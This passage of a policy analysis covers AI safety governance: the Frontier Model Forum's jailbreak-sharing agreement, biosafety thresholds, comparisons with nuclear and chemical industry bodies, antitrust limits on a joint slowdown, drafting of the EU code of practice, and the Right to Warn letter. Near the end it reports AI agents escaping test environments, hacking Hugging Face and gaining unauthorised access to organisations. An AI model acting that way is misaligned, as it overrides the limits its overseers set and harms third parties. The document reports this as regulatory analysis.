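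The last column below sorts these people by whether their work changes how a company handles its models or how officials treat the company. The sorting is a judgement based on their job descriptions, and several people could do both.

| Person | Government work | Company role | What the company mainly gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | ran tests of frontier models | OpenAI Foundation board and safety committee | safety oversight |
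| Aristedes Mahairas | FBI | head of corporate security, OpenAI | protection against theft and spying |
| Thomas Lind | AI policy for the national cyber director | cyber and strategic risk policy, OpenAI | security knowledge and political access |
| Sihao Huang | led White House science office's AI team | computing strategy, Anthropic | knowledge of chip and security policy |
| Dean Ball | helped to write the AI Action Plan | leads a policy team, OpenAI | political knowledge |
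| Chris Liddell | deputy White House chief of staff | Anthropic board | corporate governance and political access |
| Katrina Mulligan | Defense Department | government partnerships, OpenAI | contracts and access |

The security staff bring a safety practice from government to companies. METR's 2023 proposal required developers to stop thieves from copying a dangerous model's weights, and few people outside the intelligence services have experience of stopping a foreign state. Former counter-intelligence officers also know how to look for applicants with false identities and for pressure on staff after they join, both of which Anthropic warns about in its stock market filing.

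The norm of guarding models against theft spreads easily because a stolen model is a commercial loss as well as a public danger, so companies would pay for most of the security anyway. The practice may change as it moves from government to companies, since a team hired to find spies can also find employees who talk to journalists or regulators, and the company decides who counts as a risk.

The government's clearest loss is of people like Lind. As he prepared to leave, Axios reported that his departure would further deplete the administration's technical expertise. Nie Duncan thought that some officials were drawn by the chance to take part in a historic stock market flotation, and that those who wanted to shape AI governance could often do more from inside a company. Geoffrey Irving had left DeepMind for the British government because he believed they could do more from inside government.

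## The Frontier Model Forum and earlier industry safety bodies

AI companies can also pass on safety practices without anyone changing jobs, by sending staff to a common body. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced one, the Frontier Model Forum, on 26 July 2023. Their joint statement, which Google published as *Frontier Model Forum*, describes plans to work on technical tests and a public library of solutions for the industry. The companies had promised the White House five days earlier that they would set up or join such a body, so the idea was not purely their own.

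### Members, money and working groups

Amazon and Meta joined the Forum in May 2024, bringing it to six members, all American. *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026), given to a House subcommittee by the Forum's executive director, lists the same six. xAI (now SpaceXAI), Samsung and Zhipu.ai signed the Seoul commitments but do not belong to the Forum.

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission*, member fees fund its work, member representatives sit on its board, and it does not lobby. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) puts revenue at $3 million in the 2025 financial year, or about $500,000 per member. The British government spends more than twenty times the Forum's revenue on AISI. Four of the six board members worked in policy or public affairs at their companies, while biologists and security specialists did the technical work in separate groups.

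Those groups cover biology, cyberattacks, the security of AI systems and frontier safety frameworks, and the Forum has since added one on nuclear risk. Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* lists eighteen short briefs and five longer technical reports published by the end of July 2026. The Forum also runs a $12 million research fund, set up with several philanthropies. One grant supported a test of whether a model can help someone fix a failing virus experiment, with 322 questions, many of which include photographs. Both regulators and companies can use the test.

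In March 2025 all members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to warn one another about three kinds of problem: ways around a model's safeguards, attempts to steal or tamper with models, and dangerous new abilities. A company that finds a trick for getting hacking advice out of its chatbot can tell its rivals before criminals try the trick on them. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes the sharing as voluntary, narrow and restricted to members. Its February 2026 *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged collections of such tricks and planned to try sharing with other AI companies. The update did not say how many warnings members had shared and gave no example of a model that changed because of one. A commenter in an online discussion, *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, pointed out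 that the full agreement is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether or how it is enforced.

The Forum keeps this exchange separate from the incident reports that some laws require. In its slides for a NIST workshop, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the Forum advised officials not to design sharing schemes that accidentally trigger a duty to report. That is sensible up to a point, because an engineer who fears that a warning will start a legal case will consult a lawyer before alerting a rival company. But it also means that six companies can know about a danger before any regulator does. Frontier Model Forum (2026) notes that a developer may voluntarily brief an agency on terms that both sides agree to.

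### Biological tests, from the companies to a government draft

Five of the Forum's briefs are about biology, and its members were already testing for biological risk when it wrote them. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (Frontier Model Forum, 2025) compared the members' frameworks and found that the core question in all of them was whether a model significantly helps people with limited scientific training to obtain, make or use a biological weapon, compared with other resources. The details differed, as these four thresholds from May 2025 show.

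| Company | Whom the model would help | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | someone who is not an expert in the subject | other public research or tools |
| Anthropic | people with basic science or engineering training | online resources of 2023 |
| Google DeepMind | someone with few resources | no baseline listed |
| OpenAI | novices with a basic technical background | tools available in 2021 |

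The choice of baseline can decide the result. Suppose that 10 per cent of novices could complete a dangerous laboratory task with the tools of 2021, and that each of four later models raises the figure by 10 points. The fourth model's gain over the 2021 tools is 40 points, which most people would call significant. Its gain is only 10 points over the tools available just before its release, which include the third model, and every later model would also add only 10 by that measure. The Forum recognised this problem but did not settle which baseline to use. It also did not define "significant", and acknowledged that developers would have to use their own judgement.

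The Forum's version of the norm is also weaker than METR's, which required a developer without adequate safeguards to keep such a model out of use. The Forum recommended using the shared threshold mainly to decide on further assessment or safeguards, because a would-be attacker also needs a laboratory and materials, and because its members' own frameworks can still require more. The companies agreed on when to examine a model more closely, but each kept its own rule on when to stop.

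The US government had a similar threshold long before the Forum's brief. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 defined models of concern partly by whether they could substantially lower the barrier for "non-experts" to make such weapons. In draft guidelines issued in July 2024, the US AI Safety Institute told developers to compare a model's help with the alternatives. That September, Frontier Model Forum (2024) asked the institute to call this approach "marginal risk" and to warn more clearly that publishing the details of tests could help attackers.

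The U.S. AI Safety Institute used the term in its second draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), which also advised companies to share sensitive methods for detecting cyber misuse only with smaller, trusted groups. Both changes suit the Forum's members. A risk measured against existing tools looks smaller than the same risk measured alone, and a company that withholds its test questions is harder to check. Both changes are also scientifically reasonable, because a search engine can give dangerous answers too, and a published test soon ends up in some model's training data.

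NIST said it had used comments from more than 70 experts, but none of the draft's 111 endnotes names the Forum. The note on marginal risk cites an academic paper and another federal report, which the Forum had quoted in its letter. The notes on biology cite publications by OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies' biological tests most likely reached the government directly, and the Forum probably helped at most with the vocabulary. However, the Forum belonged to the institute's consortium and may have had more influence in meetings than in writing. The guidelines were voluntary and still a draft.

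### If a member ignores a norm

To join the Frontier Model Forum, a company must publicly acknowledge that its models pose risks, publish guidelines for managing them, and show that its safety reviews could delay or suspend a release. It must also promise to help fund the Forum's work for at least three years. The Forum's *Membership* sets out these conditions but lists no inspection, fine or expulsion for a member that later breaks them. Any penalty would need the support of a board made up of the company and its five competitors, which could face penalties themselves in future.

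Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause in February 2026 but remained a member of the Forum. It arguably broke no rule, because its new policy still allows for delay in two situations, but this shows how little the rule requires. The Forum can embarrass a member by publishing a standard that the member plainly fails to meet. Its latest attempt at a common standard is a scale for rating the danger of a given method of bypassing a model's cyber safeguards. The scale, described in *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, is open for public comment until 21 December 2026. If different assessors give similar ratings, a company will find it harder to dismiss a serious flaw as a minor one.

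### Navy veterans and nuclear plants

American nuclear companies built a much stronger body after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in March 1979. A valve had stuck open during the accident, as one had at an Ohio plant eighteen months earlier, but the operators in Pennsylvania had never learned the lesson from Ohio. By the end of 1979, the industry had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company that ran a nuclear plant joined. The political scientist Joseph Rees (1994) titled his history of INPO *Hostages of Each Other* because another serious accident at any plant could have turned the public against all the companies.

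In Rees's account, veterans of the nuclear navy carried the norms. INPO's first president, Eugene Wilkinson, had commanded the first nuclear submarine, and many of his senior staff had also served in the nuclear navy. Plant managers had often come from coal-fired stations and thought of a reactor as another way to boil water. The veterans taught them the navy's habits of strict procedure and constant training. They could do this partly because they already agreed on what a well-run reactor looked like. AI testers do not yet have that kind of agreement about what a safe model looks like.

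INPO sends inspectors to every plant, usually every year or two. The teams include engineers on loan from other operators, who criticize the plant and take good ideas back to their own companies. Each team watches people at work, reports to the company's chief executive and grades the plant. INPO's president showed the grades to all the chief executives at a private meeting each year, so the head of a badly run plant was there when his peers saw its grade.

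This was not enough for some executives. INPO complained for years about the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, with little effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then condemned the company's management in a report to its leaders, and the company's two top executives left early the next year. Rees concluded that INPO's private pressure worked largely because a regulator with the power to close plants stood behind it.

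It is hard to say how much safer INPO made the industry. Emergency shutdowns became much rarer during the 1980s, but the regulator tightened its own rules in the same years, and every operator belonged to INPO, so there were no non-members for comparison. The public also cannot see INPO's grades. In 1992 a federal appeals court let the regulator withhold safety reports that INPO had given it voluntarily. In June 2026 Meserole asked Congress for similar clarity about when agencies might have to disclose what AI companies tell them.

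### Whether Responsible Care cut pollution

Some chemical companies did not join Responsible Care, their industry's programme, so researchers could study non-members as well as members. The Chemical Manufacturers Association launched the programme in the United States in the late 1980s, a few years after a gas leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members had to adopt codes on pollution, accidents and the handling of chemicals. In the early years, no outsider checked whether members followed the codes, and the association expelled no one for breaking them.

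Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, asked whether members cut pollution faster than other chemical companies. They used data on the toxic releases that American plants must report to the government, covering about 3,600 plants owned by some 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by how toxic it is and estimated what a plant of a given size and line of business would normally release. They counted a plant as improved if its releases fell relative to that estimate, so that a plant wouldn't look cleaner simply because it had shrunk.

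Members did not improve faster than non-members, and some results suggested they improved more slowly. Firms that polluted heavily for their line of business were also more likely to join, although they should have had the easiest cuts left to make. King and Lenox thought that without sanctions a company could benefit from the programme's reputation while leaving the expensive work to others.

The study relied on companies' own reports of their releases, and its figures are little help in judging whether the programme could prevent another disaster like Bhopal, which was one of its purposes. Non-members may also have copied the codes, which would hide some of the benefit. Even so, the study is the best evidence here on what happens when an industry body relies on goodwill, and the Forum in its present form looks more like Responsible Care than INPO.

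| | INPO | Responsible Care, 1990s | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | all US nuclear operators | members of the main chemical trade association | six US companies |
| Checks | regular inspections, partly by peers | members assessed themselves | evidence of safety processes on joining |
| Pressure on a poor performer | grades shown to rivals, appeals to company leaders | informal | no published penalty |
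| Government power behind it | regulator could close a plant | pollution laws, separate from the codes | federal testing is voluntary |

AI companies may also feel less threatened by one another's failures than nuclear utilities did, because a chatbot's customers can switch to a rival the same day. A nuclear utility had a local monopoly and gained nothing from a distant plant's disgrace.

### How far competitors may agree

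Even if the Forum's members wanted it to have INPO's powers, competition law would limit what they could agree to, because they compete with one another. The Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually treat an agreement between rivals to limit output like price-fixing, because customers get less for their money. They are more lenient towards technical standards and shared warnings, and weigh their benefits against the harm to competition. A safety purpose does not automatically excuse an agreement. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, rejecting its argument that price competition would lead to dangerous work.

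On 18 September 2026, four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their claim that the companies agreed to slow AI development and so reduced the value of the subscriptions. The alleged deal took shape largely on 12 September, when Dario Amodei published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on slowing down, and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly agreed with him the same day. The plaintiffs also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several companies described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

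This is close to Stigler's theory, except that the plaintiffs think the companies restricted supply themselves, using safety as cover, rather than through the state. They will have difficulty proving an agreement, because courts require more than similar behaviour, and four executives who praise the same idea in public have not necessarily promised one another anything. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own and, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation.

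That leaves out the case that matters most to a cautious company, an agreement that all companies stop together. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause because it would not stop while rivals continued. Such an agreement is the obvious solution, but the plaintiffs say it is illegal. Amodei had recognized the problem in his essay, where he wrote that it would help if the government mediated safety talks between companies "or at least enable[d]" them, and asked for a narrow antitrust waiver. Altman replied that safety work need not wait for a waiver.

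A waiver from officials would only partly protect the companies. The Justice Department can promise not to prosecute, but it cannot stop private customers from suing for three times their losses. Only Congress could remove that risk, but an exemption written into law might also shelter deals that have little to do with safety. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted in November 2026 for *AI & Antitrust* opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators, which Meserole had asked for in June. Guidance should be enough for the Forum's exchange of warnings, which already operates under antitrust safeguards, but it would help much less with a joint slowdown, because the harm to competition is the purpose of that agreement.

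### A shared limit on capability

On 30 November 2026, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed a kind of joint slowdown. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they want the leading companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. This resembles METR's 2023 proposal, except that all the companies would share the same limits.

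OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the metric, which measures how well a model predicts text. If the model assigned probabilities p₁ to pₙ to the words that actually came next, its perplexity is 1/(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n). For three words with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/64, its cube root is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4, as if the model were choosing between four equally likely words each time. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Perplexity takes little compute to calculate, and it tends to fall steadily as developers train larger models on more data.

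Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for success at tasks. Kaplan knows perplexity well, having led a 2020 study at OpenAI of how predictably a closely related measure improves with scale.

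Two examples illustrate his objections. A developer could make a model less confident in every guess without changing its first choice of word. Its perplexity would get worse, but a user who always received the first choice would notice no difference. A developer that had reached the limit could also keep adding skills through reinforcement learning, which need not improve the prediction of ordinary text. Such a limit might therefore encourage the training methods that Paul Christiano warned about when he joined OpenAI's board. Practical tests would be harder to evade, but the companies would have to agree on them, and their biological thresholds show how differently they can interpret the same words.

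Any version of the limit would need someone outside the companies to measure their unreleased models. Otherwise a company could respect the limit in its products but exceed it in its laboratory, and use the stronger model to build the next one. CAISI and AISI have the skills to check, but neither has a legal right to see a model. INPO's inspectors could visit plants at known locations, whereas a training run can take place in any large data centre.

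The penalty for cheating would also have to outweigh the gain from being ahead, which for a leading developer could be enormous. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out much of the computing power that AI companies use, and together they could cut off a company that broke the limit. But antitrust law may also forbid a joint refusal to supply a competitor, and the three could not cut off a Chinese developer with its own data centres. The ozone treaty's members dealt with outsiders by restricting trade with them. Meserole told Congress that rivals can speed up their own work by training on American models' outputs, so a limit on those models might slow some foreign rivals even without sanctions. It would not slow them for long if they could also advance on their own.

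A statute could deal with several of these problems. If Congress set the limit, a company that obeyed it would be following the law rather than a pact with its competitors, and an agency could demand access and impose fines. The companies' engineers could still advise on how to measure a model, as refrigeration engineers advised on the ozone treaty, but they would no longer decide among themselves how fast to develop AI.

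## Who drafted the EU code of practice for general-purpose AI

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce the "systemic" risks they pose to health, safety, rights or society, and report serious incidents. The Act gives few details of how to do this, so the European Commission appointed thirteen independent experts to write a code of practice. They worked from September 2024 to July 2025, with advice from the companies the code would cover and from hundreds of other organisations.

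The experts had to write rules for testing before their field had agreed on what a good test was. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024), a working paper addressed partly to the code's drafters, noted that the EU was the only jurisdiction to require such evaluations and that no standards for them existed. One well-known test of scientific knowledge gave noisy results over ten runs. Meta had checked whether Llama 3 would comply with harmful requests, but not how it would behave after someone cheaply removed its safeguards. The paper proposed a standing taskforce of independent researchers to set and update standards.

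### What a company gains by signing

Companies must obey the Act whether or not they sign the code, which is voluntary. Andrews reports in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that the Commission promised signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. A company that doesn't sign must show that its own methods meet the Act's requirements equally well, which takes more work.

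However, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *The General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2025) points out that signing the code creates no legal presumption that a company complies with the Act. Another firm, Paul, Weiss, notes that the code is meant to explain existing duties without adding to or extending them. This limit mattered in 2026, when companies and officials had to work out whether the Act covered accidents during testing.

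Companies also had a reason to want the drafting to succeed. According to Slaughter and May, the Commission could have imposed its own binding "common rules" if the experts had missed the 2 August 2025 deadline or if its AI Office had found their text inadequate.

### Thirteen experts and a thousand participants

The thirteen experts served as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups:

- transparency and copyright, under Nuria Oliver and Alexander Peukert;
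- identifying and assessing systemic risks, under Matthias Samwald;
- technical safeguards, under Yoshua Bengio;
- company governance, under Marietje Schaake.

Some of the drafters had worked on earlier versions of the same norms. Markus Anderljung, a vice-chair, had co-written *From Principles to Rules*, the paper on how detailed safety rules should be. Nitarshan Rajkumar, another vice-chair, had advised the British technology secretary and helped to set up AISI. The safety frameworks that companies had agreed at Seoul to publish therefore reached Brussels partly through people who already knew them well.

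More than 1,000 people and organisations asked to take part, and the AI Office approved nearly 400 organisations. *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) appeared in November 2024 and drew on nearly 430 submissions. Two more drafts followed in December 2024 and March 2025, and the experts delivered the final text on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks late.

*Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory and its German counterpart LobbyControl, describes workshops where only model providers met the chairs. Fifteen American companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, made up nearly half of the organisations invited.

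Everyone else attended large online meetings. They had to send in questions beforehand, other participants voted on them, and the AI Office normally considered the top ten. Participants could react with emojis but could not unmute themselves or type comments. Campaigners got one workshop of their own, after the third draft. One of them recalled hearing there that only minor changes were still possible.

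### What changed between the drafts

The first draft had a single list of systemic risks. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2024), it included cyberattacks, loss of control, automated AI research, manipulation, large-scale discrimination, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The second draft split the risks into a main list, which companies had to assess, and an optional list of "additional risks for consideration". The third draft moved discrimination from the main list to the optional one.

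Under the third draft, a company had to consider an optional risk only if it could reasonably foresee the risk and the risk was specific to the model's "high-impact capabilities". The second condition excludes many risks. If a leading model ranks job applicants unfairly, for example, the company could argue that the harm isn't specific to those capabilities, because an older, weaker model might rank them just as unfairly. The risk that a model helps someone design a virus is much more likely to meet the condition, because weaker models can't give that help.

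Google and Microsoft had both asked for this change to the list. In confidential papers seen by Corporate Europe Observatory, they used identical wording to argue that discrimination should be an optional item. The group concluded that the two rivals had coordinated their positions, which seems likely, although both could have copied a trade association's text.

People who had negotiated the Act objected to the change. In their *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), to the commissioner responsible for technology, they wrote that making it voluntary to address these risks "was never the intention" of the agreement. Civil society groups also protested, in *Civil society’s urgent warning* (2025), that the draft had downgraded risks to fundamental rights and the risk that models would produce sexual images of children. The Center for Democracy and Technology noted in *Third Draft of the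 GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that the Act's preamble gives harmful bias and discrimination as examples of systemic risk.

The final code requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but they largely decide for themselves whether they have found any. Agence Europe's *AI Code of Practice* reports that Brando Benifei and Michael McNamara, who lead the European Parliament's working group on AI, welcomed the code as a "compromise".

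Some in industry wanted the code to encourage outside testing without requiring it, since the Act lets companies choose between internal and external tests and few people are qualified to assess the most advanced models. The experts kept the requirement. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes an appendix under which signatories must have independent evaluators examine their models. A company can skip this if the model is no more dangerous than one that has already passed, or if the company has searched for a qualified evaluator without finding one.

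The table sets these changes beside three others.

| Subject | Earlier text | Later text | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale discrimination | compulsory to assess (second draft) | optional (third draft) | weaker |
| Outside evaluation | required (third draft) | required, with exceptions (final code) | kept |
| Publishing safety documents | general commitment (second draft) | only where needed to assess or reduce risks (third draft) | weaker |
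| Performance indicators | included (second draft) | dropped, with firmer reporting duties (third draft) | mixed |
| Copyright in other firms' datasets | "copyright due diligence" (second draft) | "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" (third draft) | weaker |

Wolters Kluwer's *Second and Third drafts of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the change concerning publication, which matters because outsiders can't check a company's reasoning if it goes only to the AI Office. The experts explained in their *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that they replaced the performance indicators with sharper reporting commitments, which could be an improvement if officials read the reports closely.

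### The complaint of privileged access

In findings published in April 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl argued that technology companies had enjoyed "structural advantages" and used them to weaken the code. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, denied this. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) quotes him as saying that everyone "had the same opportunity to engage in the process through the same channels".

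That is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own notice of the first draft, which theinternetofthings.eu's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* reproduces. The notice lists a workshop for model providers as one of the draft's two main sources. Regnier may have meant that anyone approved to take part could send written comments, but those are a poor substitute for talking to the person drafting the clause.

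The chairs do not seem to have answered the complaint directly. Some weeks before it, Oliver, Peukert and colleagues (2025) had written in *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that they strove to make the process as transparent and accessible as possible. Google made a separate complaint in January 2025, telling the Commission that other participants heavily outweighed model developers. This was true of the large meetings but not of the developers' workshops.

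Holding some meetings with developers alone made sense. An expert who wants to require a test before each release has to know how long it takes and what access an outside tester would need, and companies might be unwilling to discuss their security in front of 400 organisations. But sources told the campaigners that participants never received the minutes of these workshops, despite a promise to share them. Without the minutes, people who weren't in the room could not dispute any claim a developer made to the chairs that a test was impractical.

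The two groups also objected to the consultants who helped the AI Office run the process. Wavestone, the lead contractor, won a Microsoft partner award while working on the code. Intellera, the second firm, was owned by Accenture, a partner of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The third, the Centre for European Policy Studies, is a think tank whose corporate members included all the largest technology companies. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reports that the groups prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman in June 2025.

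Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the campaigners consulted, said that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest. The contractors prepared meetings and, according to insiders, reviewed or summarised written submissions. A chair with hundreds of submissions to read will rely on summaries, so the contractors had some of the influence that Litfin attributed to knowledge brokers in the ozone talks. However, no one has pointed to a summary that misrepresented a submission.

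A second complaint came from Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), who wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that in the last weeks the Commission had given a few leading American companies private meetings and exclusive access to the latest text. Paul Nemitz had just retired as a director at the Commission. He and Oueslati argued that officials had come to judge the code's success by how many large companies signed it, which let companies weaken it by threatening not to sign. The US government added to the pressure with a letter criticising the code.

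### Whether the expert chairs offset the companies' access

The code kept the duty to admit outside evaluators, which companies would probably have removed if they had controlled the drafting. It also kept compulsory assessment of the gravest risks. The independent chairs are a plausible reason, because several of them specialised in these subjects and could tell whether an objection reflected a real practical problem or merely suited the company raising it.

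But companies also fought less hard on these points. Someone at a non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry's resistance to outside evaluation and risk reduction was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright". Leading developers already let METR or AISI test some of their models, so requiring outside evaluation would add fairly little to their burden. The copyright rules threatened their supply of training data, and those rules were weakened.

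The removal of discrimination from the main list is harder to explain. Google and Microsoft wanted it removed, but the four remaining risks are also close to the ones that AI safety specialists worry about most and that company frameworks tend to cover. Chairs who shared that outlook might have made the same choice without lobbying, particularly since the Act ties systemic risk to high-impact capabilities. The drafts alone are not enough to determine whether lobbying or a shared outlook mattered more. An expert's independence from a company protects against the company's interests, but it does little to protect a subject that neither of them considers central.

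The campaigners criticised the ties of the consultants but not those of the thirteen experts. The published criticisms also don't mention any expert who later joined the AI Office or a developer. Most of these criticisms date from before the code was finished, so they are weak evidence that no expert did.

### Who signed

BABL AI's *Second Draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice Released, Reflecting Stakeholder Feedback* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and Aleph Alpha committed to the code. Amazon and Microsoft also committed to it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, not the disputed section on copyright. Meta refused to sign. It had announced this decision in February 2025, before the third draft existed, and the concessions in that draft evidently did not change its decision.

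Nemitz and Oueslati thought the Commission had worried too much about getting companies to sign the code. It could have formally adopted the code, perhaps in a stricter version, and made it the official measure of compliance for everyone. This would have removed the companies' main threat. It would also have led to a more open dispute with the US government, which may be why officials preferred persuasion.

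### Enforcement since August 2026

The Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, and must wait until August 2027 for models that were already on the market when the duties began. It can now demand documents, evaluate models, request access to them and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, the maximum fine is $15 million, fifteen times the highest penalty under California's SB 53. The Commission can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled.

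Britain's AISI has the staff to test models but no legal right to see them, while the EU has the legal right but limited staff. The unit that enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose AI had 36 people when its enforcement powers began, though Fortune (2026) reported that the AI Office was adding 38 staff. The European Commission says a planned EU centre for evaluating models will not open until 2027. Until then, the AI Office can call on a Commission panel of 60 independent scientists, whose tasks include warning it of systemic risks.

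The Commission sent its first formal requests for information in August. It asked how developers secure their models, monitor them after release and allow independent testing, which some companies had wanted to make optional. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, Soares (2026) also reports that the Commission acknowledged OpenAI had failed to file a required report on an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software.

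More serious incidents followed in the summer. An OpenAI agent broke out of its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. Officials found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026).

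On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Two days later, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that these could begin in December or slip to January. The Commission confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies. It has not found that either company broke the law.

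### Whether the Act covers tests before release

Both companies may have a defence, because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on sale. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thought it a stretch to say a company had put an agent into service when it had escaped from a test.

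The Commission told Soares that the duties to assess and reduce systemic risk last for a model's "entire lifecycle", starting with its main training run. An unnamed Commission official was more cautious in the Euronews interview, which Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes. The official said the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but could do so once a model had escaped and affected the EU market.

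If a model escapes during a test in June and its developer puts it on sale in September, officials could treat the careless test as part of a poor risk assessment, because the developer had to assess the model's risks before selling it. If the developer instead scraps the model after the escape, Scannell's reading is that the Act never applied to it, however much damage it did, while the official's reading is that the damage itself makes the Act apply, provided that some of it reached the EU market.

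The official's reading fits the OpenAI case better than the Anthropic one. Hugging Face operates worldwide and the breach affected customers in the EU, but the Commission was still asking whether the other incidents had affected any organisation based there. The lifecycle reading would avoid this difficulty, though it has to overcome the exemption. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment a product enters the market, and that experts have no clear consensus on models still in testing.

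Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin suggested holding the companies to the code instead. As signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic promised to reassess risks after serious incidents, report cyber incidents and add safeguards when a risk is no longer acceptable. He thought regulators might, for example, restrict a model's internet access until its developer had fixed the problem. The code gives officials a detailed standard for judging a company's conduct, but it cannot extend the Act, so it probably can't give them a power over testing that the Act does not grant.

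## Former employees who press for safety rules

Regulators get much of their information about an AI developer from documents it supplies. Its employees could tell them more, but until May 2024 people who left OpenAI had a strong financial reason not to. That month the news site Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. The agreement also barred them from revealing that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance at OpenAI, refused to sign, although the equity made up most of his family's wealth.

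Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned equity, that he had not known about the clause and that it embarrassed him. Within days the company dropped the clause and released most former employees from their promises.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former AI company employees, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published an open letter. Six signed anonymously, including all four who were still at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of DeepMind was the only current employee to sign by name. Stars and Stripes (2024) reported that senior leaders at OpenAI had themselves raised fears of retaliation from Altman before the board briefly removed him in 2023.

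Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues (2024), in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, argued that companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems but have only weak duties to tell governments. Employees could fill the gap, but confidentiality agreements stopped them. Ordinary whistleblower laws were little help, because they mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the dangers that worried the signatories were legal. They asked companies to accept four principles:

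1. no agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and no punishing such criticism by withholding earned equity;
2. an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body;
3. a culture of open criticism, in which staff may take concerns to any of these bodies or to the public if they protect trade secrets;
4. no retaliation against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

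The fourth is the hardest for a company to accept, because the employee decides when the other routes have failed. The signatories conceded that once an adequate anonymous process existed, staff should try it first, which gave companies that disliked public leaks a reason to build one.

OpenAI replied that it valued debate, and pointed to an anonymous hotline and a new safety committee. It had announced the committee a week before the letter and, according to VentureBeat, put many of its own board members on it, so it was not the independent body the signatories wanted. In July 2024 Anthropic conceded that some of its own severance agreements had restricted criticism. That October it promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy not to use such terms to discourage people from raising safety concerns in public. The letter's first principle spread between rivals within months, probably because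 it was easy to adopt and refusing looked bad. No leading developer seems to have accepted the fourth principle.

### What reached legislators

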